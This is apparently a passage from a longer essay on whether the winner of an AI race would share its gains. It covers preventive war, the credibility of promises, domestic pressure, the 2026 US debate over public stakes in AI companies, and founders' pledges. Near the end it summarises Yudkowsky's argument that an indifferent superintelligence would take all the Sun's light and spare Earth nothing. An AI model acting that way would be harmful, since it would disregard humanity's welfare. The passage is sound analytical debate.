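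The security motive is therefore strongest before the lead is secure, while rivals can still challenge it. A leader at that stage has reason to share quickly and in a form it can't take back. If it secures its lead without sharing, the motive weakens when the leader has the most to give.

Analysts disagree about how dangerous the period would be. Katzke and Futerman take their premise from people who want the United States to race, such as Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who wrote that superintelligence would confer a military advantage "perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". If he is right, Katzke and Futerman argue, China and Russia would have good reason to strike before the work was finished. They could hit data centres and chip factories with cyberattacks, conventional missiles or even small nuclear bombs, and might judge that a limited attack would not bring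 full nuclear retaliation. A racing state could escape this risk only if its rivals failed to see what was at stake, couldn't detect the project, or expected to win the race themselves.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, also predicts that rivals will threaten sabotage against a state that seeks AI dominance. Patell and Guest place the paper at the high end of opinion on how likely preventive conflict is, and an article by Zachary Burdette and colleagues at the low end. That article lists six ways AI could cause the next big war and concludes that it probably won't.

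Katzke and Futerman want states to agree not to build superintelligence and to verify that nobody does. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks and his co-authors, favours a deliberate balance of AI capabilities. Both proposals try to stop anyone from winning outright, and neither makes sharing after victory its main answer to the danger. A leader threatened with attack could slow down or hide as easily as it could give something away.

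### Strategic benefit sharing

Some proposals do ask the leader to share its gains. *Sharing the AI Windfall* (2024), an essay on how the US government might share AI benefits abroad, treats sharing as a tool of American strategy instead of making the usual appeal to global welfare. It cites as a precedent the Marshall Plan, the American aid programme for Western Europe after the Second World War. The essay describes two strategic uses of sharing.

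The first reason to share is to bring other states into a coalition on safe AI. The essay draws on "Chips for Peace", a proposal by Cullen O'Keefe, lead author of the Windfall Clause. Members would regulate AI development at home and keep dangerous capabilities from spreading. In exchange, they would receive benefits that make up for the burden of regulation.

The other use is to protect the American lead, so that the United States could slow down and work on safety. The United States might offer competitors specialised AI models, useful mainly for defence, if they stop some high-risk development and don't steal the weights of American models, the files that contain everything a model has learned. It might also give allies such as Taiwan money and military protection in return for help securing the chip supply and enforcing export controls. In 2024, Aschenbrenner made the related suggestion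 that the United States should offer other states the peaceful benefits of superintelligence.

These are sensible trades for a leader with something to fear. But a leader that shares to protect its lead will choose benefits that leave the lead intact. The essay's options include models one to three generations behind the best, and access that the provider can monitor and switch off. According to the essay, such benefits might not persuade China to give up its own advanced AI programme, since China could end up with little in return if the United States broke its promise. To persuade China, the United States might have to share power. States that expect to be rewarded for slowing down may also speed up first so that they have more to bargain with.

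The recipients would mostly be states that could help or hurt the leader. Wiaterek and Snoeij object to this because they expect strategic benefit sharing to work as another form of soft-power rivalry between the United States and China, one that strengthens American dominance and leaves poorer countries dependent on one side or the other. In the coalition example, a country receives nothing if its participation wouldn't make an attack more likely to succeed, and many of the countries with the most to gain from AI are in that position.

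### Whether rivals would believe the winner

All of these trades require the other side to believe that the leader will keep its promises after it has won. *Sharing the AI Windfall* notes that other states may refuse a deal if they think the leader could break it with little harm to itself, even if they are wrong.

Patell and Guest study this problem in detail for promises of *restraint*, their term for not trampling other countries. Restraint is a smaller commitment for a winner than sharing, so if restraint is hard to promise, handing over wealth or power will usually be harder to promise.

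One obstacle is what they call the *power shift problem*. A country's behavior today, when others can still push back, is weak evidence of how it would behave with a decisive strategic advantage. A fine that seems enormous now could also be trivial to a country that AI has made many times richer. In their model, a penalty stops an aggressive winner only if it at least equals everything the winner would gain by breaking its promise.

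The leader also cannot prove its good intentions by making a sacrifice in advance. Such sacrifices usually work as proof because only a sincere party would make them. But an aggressive state gains even more than a restrained one from avoiding a preventive war, since it survives to exploit its advantage. It would therefore make the same sacrifice and wait.

The other obstacle is the *type shift problem*. A state may be sincere when it promises and change later, because new leaders take office or because the old ones change their minds as dominance comes within reach. Let q be the chance of such a change, c the cost to a rival of a preventive war, and V its loss if the winner tramples it. Assuming that the war would succeed in stopping the leader, the rival will hold back only if

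q ≤ c / V.

If a rival would lose 5 units by going to war and 50 from the leader's aggression, it will tolerate up to a 10% chance that a sincere leader turns aggressive. A rival would lose far more in a nuclear war, so fear of escalation makes rivals more patient. They are less patient when they can sabotage the leader with little loss to themselves.

Governments normally make promises believable partly through *audience costs*, the penalties they face at home and abroad for breaking their word. Patell and Guest doubt that these would work. American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the country seems to gain from it. Punishment by other states might not matter to a country with a decisive advantage, as Forethought also argued.

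A winner that broke its word would still lose something, because it would rule as a hated tyrant when it could have been admired and grown rich without oppressing anyone. Patell and Guest think this loss could be significant, but probably not enough to make a promise credible by itself. Part of the loss is the practical expense of ruling people who resist, which Ikenberry's victors avoid by winning consent. AI could reduce that expense by automating surveillance, policing and war. The rest is the unpleasantness of being hated, which will bother some rulers a great deal and others hardly at all.

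Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could back its promise by placing many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and using them remotely. If the United States attacked anyone, the host could seize or destroy the chips. This would give the host a lasting hold over American resources, which is close to power sharing. Such a deal would be very hard to arrange. The United States might agree to place only a few chips abroad, too few to restrain it, and an aggressive winner might take the chips back by force. Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to agree to measures like this today.

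Their more hopeful reply is that rivals may not need full reassurance, because they might also doubt that a decisive advantage is possible or that the United States is about to get one. Suppose a rival puts each of those chances at 50%, and the chance that the United States would use the advantage to trample others at 60%. The overall risk is then 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 15%, which is above the 10% that the rival would tolerate in the example. Measures that lower the chance of trampling to 35% bring the overall risk below 9%, and the rival holds back. If the rival were certain that the advantage was possible and on its way, the same measures would leave the risk at 35%. A rival that expects to catch up in a few years also needs to trust the promise only until then.

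This reply is plausible for the period before anyone has won, when such doubts are common, but it is less reassuring afterwards, when most of them have been resolved. It is also a weak argument for sharing itself. If rivals fear conquest most, a leader can make itself safe by convincing them it will not conquer them, without giving away any of its gains. Convincing restraint could then remove one of the main reasons to share. Gifts would still be useful where promises alone failed to convince, especially gifts that left other countries able to defend themselves, but a leader worried about its security will be slowest to make those.

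## The case from political pressure at home

A winning company with no foreign rival to fear is still subject to a government, which in a democracy has to please voters. The government can tax or expropriate part of the company's gains, and voters can press it to do so. A company that expects this may prefer to give something away first, on its own terms. The rulers of a winning state may reason the same way if their citizens could vote them out or overthrow them.

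### Why a passing threat buys little

Elites have given way to this kind of pressure before. In 1832, 1867 and 1884, a British Parliament dominated by the propertied classes extended the vote, until most men had it. Higher taxes on the rich and more spending on the poor eventually followed. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson ask why the elite gave up so much control when it could have handed out money instead.

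Their answer is that threats of revolution are temporary. In a bad year the poor may be angry and organised enough to overthrow the elite, which can offer them money to stay calm. But once the threat has passed, the elite has no reason to keep paying. The poor know this, so they hold out for the vote, which lets them set taxes in quiet years as well.

Suppose the elite can transfer at most 10 units a year, and the threat returns in any later year with probability q. If the poor value each year at 90% of the one before, all the later years together count for nine times as much as this one. Payments that the elite makes only under threat are then worth

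10 + 90q

to the poor. Suppose also that a revolution would gain them 60. If the threat returns one year in ten, the payments are worth only 19, and the poor will revolt. With the vote they would collect 10 every year, worth 100 in all, so they accept the vote and stay at home. The elite would rather pay taxes than lose everything, so it offers the vote.

If the threat of revolution returns often, however, the elite can use payments to avoid being overthrown and keep its monopoly on power. At q = 0.6, the payments are worth 64, which is enough to prevent a revolution. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why Germany, which had the strongest socialist movement in Europe, built an early welfare state while its elite kept control.

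Other economists dispute the theory. Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico argue that many in the British elite wanted a wider electorate for their own benefit, because it would make politicians spend on public goods such as clean water instead of on favours. But fear played some part in 1832. Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck found that places close to the farm riots of 1830 and 1831 were more likely to elect supporters of reform.

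Anger at an AI company could easily be temporary, set off by a wave of layoffs or an accident. If the company responds with a large donation, it can stop donating when the anger fades. The public would do better to ask for something that lasts, such as voting shares or a tax law, and would need to ask early. If people expect AI to make the winner safe from public pressure within a few years, q is close to zero, and a promise of future payments is worth almost nothing.

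### Assets that cannot leave

Governments can put pressure on companies even without riots. In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), the economist Raymond Vernon described what happened to foreign firms that opened mines and oil fields in poorer countries. A government that wants a mine offers generous terms, because the company can go elsewhere. Once the company has built a mine it can't move, the government starts to ask for more. Vernon called this the *obsolescing bargain*.

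Suppose a mine costs 100 units to build and then earns 20 a year after running costs. Once the mine is built, the company will keep running it at any tax below 20 a year, because closing it would earn nothing. The government can therefore take nearly all the income, even though the company would then never recover the 100 units it spent. Chile went further in 1971 and nationalised copper mines that American companies had developed.

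AI companies also build data centres, which they cannot move. In June 2026 Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, appeared with the governor of Michigan at the site of one covering 1.65 million square feet. *Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman are all talking* (Cappelletti and Kim, 2026) reports that by then Ohio and Virginia were reconsidering the tax incentives they had once used to compete for such buildings. This looks much like Vernon's pattern. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, wanted to block new data centres until their developers agreed to pay for their own electricity, grids and water.

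But much of an AI company's value is easier to move than a mine. Its models are files, its researchers can emigrate, and it could build its next data centre abroad. Critics of the main American proposal for public ownership told The Center Square that it would drive AI work offshore. The US government can make such a move harder with export controls on chips and models, but it can't stop researchers from leaving.

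Technology that changes quickly also protects its owner. When Stephen Kobrin tested Vernon's idea on manufacturing in the 1980s, he found that firms in fast-changing industries did not steadily lose their bargaining power, because the host country still needed what they would develop next. A government that seized an AI company would get its current models, but might not get the next ones if the best staff left. This protection would weaken if AI systems took over most of the research, since the government could then seize those systems too.

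### The American debate of 2026

Americans spent much of 2026 arguing over whether AI companies should give the public a share. That debate is the closest thing to a real-world test of the theory, although none of the companies had more than a commercial lead.

President Trump's administration had already made public ownership less unusual. In 2025 it demanded a 10% stake in the chipmaker Intel as it wound up a government grant, and it later announced deals with more than two dozen companies (Wilkins and Tucker, 2026, *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*). Altman had first pitched a public stake in AI in early 2025 (Stan, 2026, *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*).

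On 1 June 2026 Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator from Vermont, told the Senate that he would propose a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies, payable in stock. He had chosen 50% to give the public a say in decisions. Altman asked to see him that week. They met for nearly an hour, and Altman said that he also wanted the public to own equity in AI companies but could not support 50%. Sanders's staff told Cappelletti and Kim that Altman had not committed to any of the senator's main points.

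Trump took up the idea on 5 June. He spoke of "a partnership with the American public" and had a small stake in mind, Axios reported in *Trump* (2026). David Sacks, his former AI adviser, opposed government stakes but admitted that the idea appealed even to conservatives, according to Ma (2026). Alex Karp, the head of the software company Palantir, warned other technology executives that supporters of nationalising AI companies had momentum.

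On 10 June, Anthropic published its own proposals for what the government should do if unemployment, then at 4.3%, reached 5%, 10% or an unspecified "unprecedented" level (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic just proposed taxing itself*). For the last case, the company listed basic income, sovereign wealth funds and ways of sharing equity. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested that taxes on "relevant companies" or higher capital gains taxes could pay for a basic income. On the same day, Trump said he would soon meet AI executives to discuss "giving back something to the public".

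Anthropic's plan came close to an ex ante pledge because it tied sharing to future events. But it was advice to the government and did not bind the company to pay. Its most generous measures would start only after a great many people had lost their jobs, and with them their power to strike, though they would still be able to vote.

On 18 June, Sanders introduced a bill to create a *sovereign wealth fund*, a pool of investments that a government owns. The fund would hold stock in AI companies with annual sales above $200 million. Roll Call (2026) judged the bill unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. A release from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, estimated that the stock would be worth $7 trillion at current prices. A 5% annual payout would be $350 billion, or slightly more than $1,000 for each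 person in America. A seven-member commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would vote the shares and could block decisions it thought harmful.

The administration could not agree on how to structure any AI stakes. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put the shares into Trump Accounts, a new type of investment account for children, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a sovereign wealth fund. Semafor's *Trump advisers weigh structure of AI stakes* reported that most of the industry apart from OpenAI was very hard to persuade.

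In early July the Financial Times reported that Altman was suggesting a 5% stake in each leading AI company. Tom's Hardware called this the smallest figure yet and noted that Google, Meta and Anthropic had given no sign of taking part. At the $850 billion valuation that Stan cites for OpenAI, 5% would be worth about $42 billion and Sanders's 50% about $425 billion.

In a June survey, about seven in ten Americans sided with Sanders, saying the government should require AI companies to transfer half their stock to a public fund, according to Fortune's *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers* (2026). But by early December, Sanders's fund had not become law, and no company appears to have agreed to hand over a stake.

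Sanders had also proposed in September, with Representative Greg Casar, to ban superintelligence and pause the most advanced AI development until new safety rules were in place. Both measures would prevent some of an AI company's gains rather than share them. A frightened public may want the technology stopped more than it wants a dividend, and a company can't easily satisfy that demand by giving people shares.

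Gioino (2026) writes in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* that Sanders will have a Senate majority behind him when he tries again in January. That also improves the prospects of his other AI bills. But a bill still needs the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto, and Trump has backed only a small stake.

### The cheaper defence

California held a related vote in November on Proposition 40, which would have imposed a one-time 5% tax on the wealth of the state's billionaires, including several technology company founders. The union behind it expected it to raise $100 billion, mostly for healthcare. Opponents spent $378 million, more than ten times as much as supporters, and voters rejected it by 52.8% to 47.2%, as Hwang (2026) reports in *Billionaires spent $378 million to kill California’s wealth tax. It worked*.

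The campaign therefore cost the opponents less than half a cent for every dollar the tax was supposed to raise. A threatened winner can fight, as these opponents did, but the argument from political pressure tends to assume that it must either give something or lose more.

Suppose a levy would take 50 units from a company and has a 30% chance of passing. The company could give away 5 units to calm the public, or spend half a unit on a campaign against the levy. The probabilities below are invented, but they show why the gift might be a worse deal for the company even if it makes the levy less likely to pass than the campaign would.

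| Response | Units spent | Chance that the levy passes | Total expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 30% | 15 |
| Give to the public | 5 | 10% | 10 |
| Campaign against the levy | 0.5 | 15% | 8 |

Money was not the only reason for the result in California. Governor Gavin Newsom and other prominent Democrats opposed the tax, and some voters probably accepted their argument that a one-time levy would not fix the state's finances. The same voters extended a higher income tax on people earning over $371,000. Voters in Washington state kept a 9.9% tax on household income over $1 million, and Colorado adopted higher rates for high earners. Campaign spending was far lower in those two states, according to ABC News' *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback* (2026).

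So voters will sometimes tax the rich, and the survey on AI stock may reflect a real wish to do so. But respondents answered it before anyone had spent hundreds of millions of dollars arguing against the idea. A narrow defeat after such a campaign suggests that a forty-point lead could shrink a good deal, although the comparison is loose because a tax on personal wealth differs from a levy on AI companies.

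Californians also narrowly passed Proposition 42, which bans future state taxes on people's financial assets. Only another ballot measure can undo it. In Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, the poor use a moment of strength to secure rules that will protect them later. Here, opponents of the wealth tax secured a rule that protects wealth from later taxes. A winner might likewise spend some of its gains on making itself harder to tax, so if the public waits for those gains to arrive, the rules may already have changed.

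### Fair return or insurance

People who want AI companies to share usually appeal to fairness. Sanders, in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, argues that AI was built on humanity's collective knowledge, so the wealth from it should benefit humanity. On this view, the companies owe the public a return for using that knowledge. An executive who accepted this argument would want to share even if nobody could force the company to.

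The other reading is that AI companies offer shares as insurance. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may want protection against regulation, Chinese competition and their own difficulty in making a profit. Shares suit this purpose better than cash because a government that owns part of a company earns more when the company does, so it has a reason to regulate the company lightly and protect it. According to Stan, critics of Trump's plan feared this incentive. Fortune (2026) also objected that buying shares in companies that lose tens of billions of dollars a year is closer to a bailout than to a wealth fund.

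Some evidence supports the first reading. Altman proposed a public stake more than a year before Sanders proposed to take one. Anthropic argued for giving everyone an account that holds capital, with priority for people whose jobs AI threatens. The bill had little chance of passing, and neither company needed to go as far as it did to respond to it.

The terms and timing of OpenAI's offer fit insurance against political pressure better than sincere giving. Altman met Sanders just after the senator announced his plan. Axios noted in *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) that the 5% figure emerged while the White House was deciding when OpenAI could release its most powerful models widely. OpenAI also wanted its competitors to give up similar stakes. A sincere giver might reasonably want that too, to avoid a disadvantage in raising money, but a company that simply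 thought it owed the public 5% could have handed over its own shares first.

The offer would have made little sense as protection against Sanders's bill alone. Giving up 5% of a company to avoid losing 50% is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of the larger loss by at least ten percentage points, and in July 2026 that chance may have been below ten percent to begin with. The offer makes more sense as protection against later Congresses, or as a way to gain favour with an administration that controlled the release of OpenAI's products. Altman may also have believed in sharing and seen that it was useful. People often have both motives, and outsiders can rarely tell how much each contributes.

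Suppose OpenAI won and no longer faced the threat of regulation or seizure. The public would keep any shares the company had already transferred, whatever its motive. But if it had transferred them mainly as insurance against that threat, it would have little reason to add to the 5%, however large its gains became. If it thought it owed the public a return, it would have reason to give more as its profits grew.

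### What a government can compel

In the same summer, the US government showed how much power it still had over the leading companies. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which it could not restore until 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's October analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, concluded that the government had in practice created a licensing system, even though Trump's June order on AI oversight disclaimed one.

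Anthropic was among the world's most valuable private companies at the time, and it still had to obey its government. Even a large commercial lead therefore doesn't free a company from government authority. Officials can keep a product off the market, and a company whose revenue depends on new models will make some effort to avoid that. If the government wanted a share of the gains, it could make sharing them a condition of release.

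The government did not openly use the controls to demand payment in 2026. They stopped Anthropic from supplying models, but nothing required the company to pay anyone. According to Semafor, the controls came after the early talks on equity stakes and unsettled the industry further. The power to block a company is a strong bargaining tool, but whoever holds it decides what to ask for in return.

In the United States, the president and a few cabinet members mostly made the administration's deals for stakes in companies. Wilkins and Tucker support public equity because it could give people a say in how AI changes their work and society, but they complain that public debate played little or no role in these deals. An official can accept a stake in return for favourable treatment, and the stake may bring ordinary people very little. Sanders's plan would have set up a commission and guaranteed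 a dividend by law. A private deal between a company and a president might include neither, and the next president could change its terms.

The government's hold could also weaken as the company's lead grew. If the company's system ran the country's cyber defences, withdrawing it could endanger the government itself, whereas withdrawing a chatbot for three weeks inconveniences its customers. The company could then demand better terms. But police could still enter its offices and its data centres would still need electricity, so it could not refuse to obey unless it was also strong enough to resist the state.

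### Sharing that stops at the border

Almost everyone in the American debate wanted to share AI's gains with Americans. Sanders argued that AI's wealth must benefit humanity, yet his bill would have paid people in America. Trump spoke of making the American public rich, and Anthropic's proposals were for the US government to carry out at home. Sanders's argument from collective knowledge seems to entitle an Indian programmer or a Nigerian novelist to the same return as an American, since AI companies also used their work to train models.

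If Sanders's fund had divided its $350 billion among the world's 8.2 billion people, each would have received about $43. American politicians have a reason to prefer paying a thousand dollars each to people who can vote for them. Norway's oil fund holds more than $390,000 for each citizen, by Zuckerman's figures. Norway is also one of the world's most generous foreign aid donors, giving about 1% of its national income. A rich democracy that shared an AI windfall might do the same, helping people abroad but keeping nearly all the money at home.

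Sharing at home could even make sharing abroad harder. If Americans owned half of the leading AI companies, part of their yearly dividend would come from what those companies charged foreigners. A president who proposed to supply AI cheaply to poorer countries would be asking voters to accept a smaller dividend.

Foreign governments have some leverage of their own. They can tax what an American company sells in their country, and once it has built a data centre there, they can demand better terms, as the theory of the obsolescing bargain predicts. Patell and Guest's proposal to place American chips in another country would deliberately give that country this leverage. But the government of a country with few customers and no data centres has almost nothing to bargain with.

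### When the winner holds the government

Political pressure at home also works only if someone other than the winner controls the government, and a company with enough money can influence who does. Sanders raised the AI industry's growing election spending at his meeting with Altman, and wealthy donors in California spent heavily to try to stop a single tax. Voters still make the final decision, and they have rejected well-funded campaigns fairly often. But if a small group ran both the leading AI company and the state, voters would no longer have that check, because the group would control the officials who could tax it.

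A ruling group that controls the state but still fears revolt may share, as the sultans of Oman did. In the earlier example, the poor could expect 60 units from a revolution, which forced the elite to give them the vote. If automated police reduced that expected gain to 5, a single payment of 5 would prevent a revolt, which is the political half of the intelligence curse.

Votes are a more durable source of pressure than strikes or riots, because a citizen whose work has lost its value can still vote. An established democracy could tax an AI windfall long after its people had stopped producing anything the winner needed. This would depend on the losers of elections continuing to accept the results, and on soldiers and officials refusing to help anyone who did not. In later work on coups, Acemoglu and Robinson point out that an elite can take back the vote when it stands to lose enough under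 democracy and little enough from a coup. A very large windfall would give a winner more to lose from taxation, and AI that could replace soldiers and officials would remove many of the people who might refuse to take part in a coup.

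## The case from values and low cost

The motives so far all depend on something the winner wants or fears from other people. A winner might also share because it would like them to live well and would be so rich that it barely noticed the cost. A little goodwill would be enough if the economy had grown enormously.

### How cheap comfort could become

The blogger Scott Alexander made this argument in reply to a fear in Silicon Valley that anyone who doesn't get rich in the next few years will join a "permanent underclass". In *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, he jokes that even if a few oligarchs end up owning everything, the worst case for everyone else is owning a habitable moon in one of Dario Amodei's galaxies. His follow-up, *Open Thread 415* (2026), gives the numbers.

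If AI makes the economy 100 times larger, 1% of it will equal the whole of today's economy. Redistributing that 1% would keep people who own no capital as well off as they are now. If the economy grows a millionfold, as it might if people settled the solar system, 0.0001% would be enough. In general, if the economy grows by a factor of G, the share needed is 1/G.

The table extends the calculation to other amounts of growth, assuming the population stays the same. Today's average income is low by the standards of rich countries, so the last column shows the cost of giving everyone five times that amount.

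| Growth of the economy | Share that gives everyone today's average income | Share that gives everyone five times as much |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 50% | more than there is |
| 10-fold | 10% | 50% |
| 100-fold | 1% | 5% |
| 10,000-fold | 0.01% | 0.05% |
| Millionfold | 0.0001% | 0.0005% |

Alexander compares these shares with what Americans already redistribute, about 2% of income through charity and 25% through government. Taxes are compulsory, so the 25% is weak evidence of what a winner that answers to no government would do. The 2% is voluntary, and it is twice the share needed after 100-fold growth, so at today's rate of giving, half of all charity would have to reach people without capital. But Americans give much of it to churches, universities and other causes that do little for the poor.

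Sharing also becomes cheap only after the economy has grown. At 30% a year, 100-fold growth would take more than 17 years, and many people could lose their jobs long before then. If a fifth of people had lost their incomes when the economy was only 1.5 times its current size, giving them today's average income would take 0.2 / 1.5, or about 13% of output. Alexander accepts that workers in the first industries affected may run out of savings before the boom arrives. People with savings might need no help, since $25,000 in shares would become $2.5 million if shares grew 100-fold with the economy, but most people in the world have far less than $25,000 to invest.

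### What AI founders have promised

The joke about Amodei's galaxies refers to the Giving What We Can pledge, which Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has taken. The standard pledge is to give away 10% of income, although Alexander describes Amodei's as 10% of his wealth. The pledge is morally but not legally binding.

In January 2026, Amodei announced a much larger promise in an essay on the risks of AI. All seven of Anthropic's co-founders would give away 80% of their wealth, as Fore (2026) reported in *Anthropic's billionaire cofounders are giving away 80% of their wealth*. Forbes then put each founder's fortune at about $3.7 billion, so the promise was worth about $21 billion. Amodei argued that the rich have an obligation to help prevent a concentration of wealth "that will break society". He also suggested that in a rich enough world, companies might keep paying employees long after their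 work had lost its economic value.

Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing describes the pledge more narrowly, applying the 80% only to the founders' personal shares in Anthropic, according to *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026). At the price set for the listing in November, the promised 80% was worth $112 billion. Because the pledge is a percentage, the amount the founders keep also grows with the company. The remaining fifth came to about $4 billion each on average, more than each founder's entire estimated fortune in January.

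The founders could still change their minds. Canelakes notes that the filing calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent and leaves the timing, amounts and recipients open. There is some sign, though, that the intention predates their wealth. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, retells a story from Jared Kaplan, another founder, about a car journey he and Amodei spent discussing which charities could do the most good. They were doctoral students at the time, and neither had much to give.

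About half of Anthropic's employees have also joined a donation scheme in which the company adds between one and three shares for every share an employee pledges. Canelakes cites an estimate that they had pledged $23 billion in stock, to which the company would add $53 billion. Two early investors, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, went beyond a pledge and moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not profit from it personally.

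Promises at other AI companies vary in what they cover:

- **Sam Altman of OpenAI** signed the Giving Pledge in May 2024, as Pollard (2024) reported in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman joins the ranks of Warren Buffett*. Its signatories promise more than half of their wealth, either during their lives or in their wills, and the Chronicle of Philanthropy (2019) describes it as nonbinding. Altman's fortune of about $2 billion came from other investments at the time, not from a stake in OpenAI, according to Quartz. The pledge would therefore cover little of what OpenAI gained by winning, unless Altman came to own part of the company.
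- **Elon Musk**, the founder of xAI, has signed the Giving Pledge too. When the economist Daron Acemoglu challenged him to donate his fortune by 2036, Musk replied that he would do "something along these lines", Fortune (2026) reports. In October he promised to donate some shares in his own company, according to Pollard and Grantham-Philips.
- **David Silver**, who left Google DeepMind and founded Ineffable Intelligence, has promised all the money he makes from his shares in the company. Tech.eu's *Ineffable Intelligence launches with record-breaking $1.1B Seed round* (2026) reports that he made the commitment through the charity Founders Pledge. That charity's standard agreement is legally binding, so if Silver signed it, this promise is both the most complete and the firmest. But his company was worth only $5.1 billion at its launch.

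AInauten's *These AI Barons Are Ready to Give Away Their Fortunes*, a summary of an August 2026 WIRED article, describes promises of this kind as voluntary and open-ended, with little legal force.

If the Anthropic founders keep their promises, they would give roughly enough for the future that Alexander describes, but only if that future arrives and the money goes to people without capital. They have promised about 7.5% of a company worth $1.5 trillion. If Anthropic owned a tenth of the world's wealth after 100-fold growth, that 7.5% would be 0.75% of all wealth, so the seven founders would have supplied three-quarters of the 1% in Alexander's example. After millionfold growth, they would have supplied 7,500 times the amount needed. Today, the same shares would provide a single payment of about $14 to each person in the world.

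A winner can also want to help people without wanting to give its gains away. Semafor reports that Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, expects his companies to do far more good than his charity, and that Musk agreed. Musk has also said that it is very hard to give money away in a way that truly helps people. A winner that believed both claims could keep nearly everything and sincerely consider itself generous.

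### Why a winner might feel obliged

The promises above rest partly on a sense of duty. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, argue that everyone in the world is entitled to benefit materially from advanced technology, including people who did nothing to create it. They offer five arguments:

- **Human rights.** People have a claim to a technology if they need it to secure essentials such as food, health and education.
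- **Beneficence.** A powerful technology is an opportunity to do great good, and human potential goes to waste if its owners don't take it.
- **Luck of birth.** Nobody chooses where to be born, yet birthplace has a large effect on how a person's life goes.
- **The tree of knowledge.** Inventors build on knowledge that people all over the world have created together.
- **Economic justice.** The rules of the world economy helped to cause the inequality into which new technologies arrive.

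Low cost most directly strengthens the argument from beneficence, because a very rich winner can't easily claim that helping is too expensive. The arguments from knowledge and justice concern what the winner owes, so they would apply even if sharing were expensive. The tree of knowledge argument resembles Bernie Sanders's case for public ownership.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh don't think any one argument settles the matter, and they point out two gaps in the argument from human rights. People have usually assigned the duty to protect human rights to states, so a company might reply that this is the government's job. The argument also loses its force once people's basic needs are met. A winner persuaded only by this argument could stop sharing once everyone had a modest standard of living, however much it had left.

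Holders of a valuable technology have sometimes hidden it and sometimes shared it. In the early 1600s, the Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London, developed forceps that could save mothers and babies in difficult births, and hid them for more than three generations to protect the family business. In 1959 the Volvo engineer Nils Bohlin invented the modern three-point seat belt, and after some discussion the company let other manufacturers use the design for free. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh cite estimates that the belt has saved 250,000 to 350,000 lives in the United States alone.

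Volvo decided to share its seat belt after inventing it, so this is a small example of an ex post motive. But Volvo gave up only royalties and a safety advantage, and could still sell cars. The Chamberlens' business relied on their secret, and they kept it even though sharing it would have saved lives. The contrast fits the idea that people share more readily when they give up less by doing so, although two cases can't establish it.

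### The $77 objection

A low cost makes giving easier, but it isn't a reason to give. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of superintelligence, made this point in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), replying to the claim that superintelligent AIs would leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large.

If such AIs built a shell around the Sun to capture all its energy, leaving a gap to keep Earth lit would lose them only about 4.5 ten-billionths of that energy, because Earth blocks only that fraction of the Sun's light. Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, had about $170 billion, and the same fraction of his fortune is $77. But nobody can expect Arnault to give them $77 merely because he can afford it.

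An AI that cared nothing about humanity would take the light, because taking it would help slightly with everything else the AI wanted and sparing it would bring no gain. Yudkowsky accepts that Arnault could spend $77 on a biscuit "if he wanted to", but thinks that whether he would do so depends almost entirely on whether he wants to, and very little on his $170 billion.

The example is about minds with no interest in the thing they could pay for. Yudkowsky says explicitly that it doesn't mean Arnault has never done any good. A human winner would probably care about other people at least somewhat, so the cost matters. Suppose a winner owned nearly everything and would give up at most 0.1% of its wealth to keep everyone else comfortable. After 100-fold growth, comfort for all would cost 1% of its wealth, and it would refuse. After 10,000-fold growth, the cost would be 0.01%, and it would pay.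 An indifferent winner would refuse however small the cost became.

Sparing Earth also differs from giving money to a stranger because the winner could help all 8.2 billion people with a single decision. Giving each of them $77 would cost Arnault more than $630 billion, nearly four times his fortune. His refusal to send money to one stranger is therefore weak evidence about what a mildly generous person would do with the whole planet at stake.

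Still, people often fail to do good even when it costs little. One in ten people live on less than $3 a day, according to Gabriel and Kasirzadeh. Giving each of them $3 a day would cost about $900 billion a year, which is less than 1% of the world economy. Rich countries have not done it, even though most of their citizens presumably care a little about the poor. Wars and bad governments can also keep help from reaching people, but the example suggests that mild concern and a low cost may not be enough when nobody in particular has to act. A single winner couldn't wait for others to pay, which might make it more likely to help.

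A generous winner may have priorities other than sharing its gains with everyone. Pollard reports that animal welfare and anti-poverty charities expect money from Anthropic's employees. According to the US Treasury secretary, at least one founder planned to donate to Trump Accounts, which are for American children. These could all be good uses of the money, but a winner could fund many good causes and still leave some people with nothing.

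Human feelings can also be worse than indifference. An AI with no interest in people would harm them only when they were in its way, whereas a human ruler may hate a rival, a religion or a neighbouring country. With great wealth, such a ruler could cheaply look after everyone else and just as cheaply exclude or punish the hated group.

### Comfort without power

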